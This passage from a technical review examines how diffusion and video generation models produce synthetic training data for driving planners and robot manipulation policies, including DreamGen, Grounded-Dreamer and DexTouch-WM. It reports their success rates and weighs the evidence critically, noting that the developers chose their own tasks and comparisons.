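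MDG can generate a whole scene in one denoising step. Huang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the surroundings largely determine what each vehicle does. That is reasonable for a car in a motorway lane but not for one at a fork, where a single step from pure noise tends to produce the average of the possible futures. They recommend removing the noise gradually along the time axis when varied predictions are needed, so that each vehicle's trajectory can settle on one road.

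On nuPlan, MDG acts as the planner after training on recorded driving. This tests a driving policy but not synthetic training data, so neither simulator provides evidence that a policy trained on diffusion-generated traffic drives better, on recorded logs or on roads.

### Recovering actions from video

Many robots work from camera images, and video generators trained on internet footage can depict movements that no robot dataset contains. A generated video has no actions, however, and a policy needs them. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, a project of the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities, solve this in four steps:

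1. Fine-tune a video generator on recordings of a robot under human control.
2. Give it a photograph of a starting scene and a written instruction, and let it generate a video of the robot doing the task.
3. Infer the actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that takes two frames and predicts the actions between them.
4. Train a policy on the videos and the inferred actions, with or without real trajectories.

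Jang and colleagues train the inverse dynamics model with flow matching, so it can represent several action sequences that lead from one frame to the next. But it can recover only information in the frames, and according to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a video can show a successful grasp without encoding the forces and contacts that a real one requires.

On hardware, Jang and colleagues deliberately gave the policies few real trajectories, then added synthetic ones. Training drew equally on the two kinds.

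| Robot | Tasks | Real trajectories per task | Synthetic trajectories per task | Success without and with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 10 (25 for folding) | 300 | 37% → 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 10 | 100 | 23% → 37% |
| SO-100 arm | 2 | 10 and 13 | 40 and 50 | 21% → 45.5% |

In a simulated kitchen benchmark with 24 tasks, success rose by a similar amount each time the synthetic data was multiplied. Policies trained only on synthetic trajectories succeeded 20.6% of the time. The video generator was trained on 1,200 human demonstrations, while the policies in the smallest setting received only 720 real trajectories, so some of their gain may have come from real data that reached them through the generator. The method also requires a lot of computation. Generating 240,000 trajectories took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 processor-minutes each.

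DreamGen used generated videos to teach a humanoid robot behaviours missing from its recorded data. It fine-tuned a video generator on 2,884 recordings of the robot picking things up and putting them down, then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours, such as pouring water. A policy trained only on those videos scored 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for one trained on the recordings. In 13 tasks set in new places, the scores were 28.5% and 0% respectively. These results show that video generators can usefully extend a robot dataset, but not that they reproduce its modes or how often each one occurs.

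### Checking the generated trajectories

Much of the later work tries to remove trajectories that look right but would fail. *EVA* (2026) rewards the video generator when the inferred actions are smooth and stay within the robot's limits. With the same amount of generated data, this raised a policy's average success rate on three simulated tasks from 54.3% to 63.7%. Rewarding smoothness might also remove movements that should be abrupt, such as a hammer blow. *VeriTouch* (2026) screens generated images and touch readings before it infers any actions.

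In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) check each trajectory in a physics simulator. They reconstruct the scene from a few photographs, and a program collects 100 to 150 simulated runs per task. They use these runs to train the video generator and the inverse dynamics model. The generator then produces realistic videos from real scenes, and the simulator replays the actions inferred from them. Only trajectories that complete the task go into the training data.

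The results were tested on a Franka arm with seven tasks and 20 trials of each. The two policies were a diffusion policy and π0.5, a large pretrained model that takes camera images and written instructions. The table averages their success rates over the seven tasks.

| Training data per task | Diffusion policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulator trajectories | 4% | 9% |
| 5 real trajectories | 9% | 14% |
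| 50 synthetic trajectories | 43% | 55% |
| A few real and 50 synthetic | 53% | 66% |
| 50 real trajectories | 54% | 64% |

Synthetic data alone fell about 10 points short of the same amount of real data, and adding a few real trajectories closed the gap. With 20 trials, chance can easily shift one task's result by 10 points, so the averages are more reliable than the results for individual tasks.

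Average success fell sharply when the training data included trajectories that had not passed the check. When they made up a fifth of the data, success was 33% for the diffusion policy and 42% for π0.5. When they made up half, it was 21% and 24%. But the check also changes the mode weights, as the filters for steered trajectories do, because grasps that fail more often in the simulator become rarer in the training data.

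Synthetic data did far better than real data in backgrounds and lighting that the real demonstrations did not cover, averaging 49% against 16% for π0.5. Jiang and colleagues deliberately varied the backgrounds and lighting in the synthetic scenes, so this result measures the value of variety, not fidelity.

### Keeping the real actions

Inferring actions is unnecessary if a person or a recording supplies them. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) let people operate a robot inside a learned video model, which shows the result of each command in real time. The model is a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models but faster, and jumps from a high noise level to a much lower one. The people supply the different ways of doing a task, so the model only has to predict the results of their commands.

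Wang and colleagues trained policies on four real tasks and one simulated task, using either 100 generated or 100 real demonstrations per task. A diffusion policy scored 87.9% with generated data and 90.3% with real data. ACT, another policy that predicts short action sequences, scored 76.2% with generated data and 73.6% with real data. They describe the generated data as comparable in quality, which is consistent with these results, but a third policy, π0.5, scored 73.1% with generated data and 88.8% with real data. The method also reduces real data collection by less than the demonstration counts suggest, because the video model for each real task first needed about 600 real episodes of unscripted play, or six hours of recording.

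Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexTouch-WM*, kept recorded actions and generated only the images and touch readings that followed. They replaced 100 of 200 real trajectories with generated ones and tested three policies on four tasks with a robotic hand. They adapted one version of their model to the tasks with robot data and the other with a mixture of robot and human data.

| Policy | 200 real | 100 real, 100 generated (robot data) | 100 real, 100 generated (robot and human data) |
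|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| π0.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| X-VLA | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Average scores fell in five of the six comparisons. On the task of standing a bottle upright, X-VLA's score dropped from 0.60 to zero with the mixed version. Qin and colleagues did not include policies trained on the 100 real trajectories alone, so it is unclear whether the generated half helped a little, had no effect or did harm.

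### Missing failures

Qin and colleagues also ran the policies inside their model, which revealed an error in mode weights. π0.5 scored 0.63 on the real hand but 0.92 inside the model adapted with robot data. FTP-1's score rose from 0.73 to 0.90, while X-VLA's fell. For two of the three policies, the model turned many failures into successes, so a policy trained on such data would learn that poor actions work.

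Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, trace this optimism to training mostly on successful demonstrations. They run the policy on a real robot, record its successes and failures, and fine-tune a diffusion video model on both. They then run the policy inside the improved model, use a second network to identify the successful runs, and train the policy on these and the successful real runs. On five groups of tasks with a real arm, the success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above the original policy's. They attribute 11.6 points to the generated runs, so most of the improvement came from elsewhere, presumably the new real runs.

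*FailureGen* (2026) deliberately makes failures more common by transferring motion from recorded failures into scenes where the robot had succeeded. In a preliminary test, a failure detector trained on real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for one trained on real videos alone. The experiment did not involve training a policy.

### Makers testing their own systems

The builders of each system also chose the tasks, the competing methods and the settings. NVIDIA has a further interest in DreamGen's success because it develops GR00T N1, one of the policies tested, and sells the many processors the method needs. This makes the size of the gains uncertain, though it does not mean the results are wrong.

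Comparisons between systems are especially vulnerable to uneven tuning. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a rival method, RIGVid, averaged 8%, which they call well below expectations. They attribute this to its errors in tracking hands and its sensitivity to camera movement, but its own developers might have tuned it better.

Some findings are more reliable. Jiang and colleagues, who work outside NVIDIA, also found that policies can learn from actions inferred from generated video, so that result does not depend on one company's work. Qin and colleagues had no reason to make their own model look worse, so the lower scores they report with their generated data are also credible.
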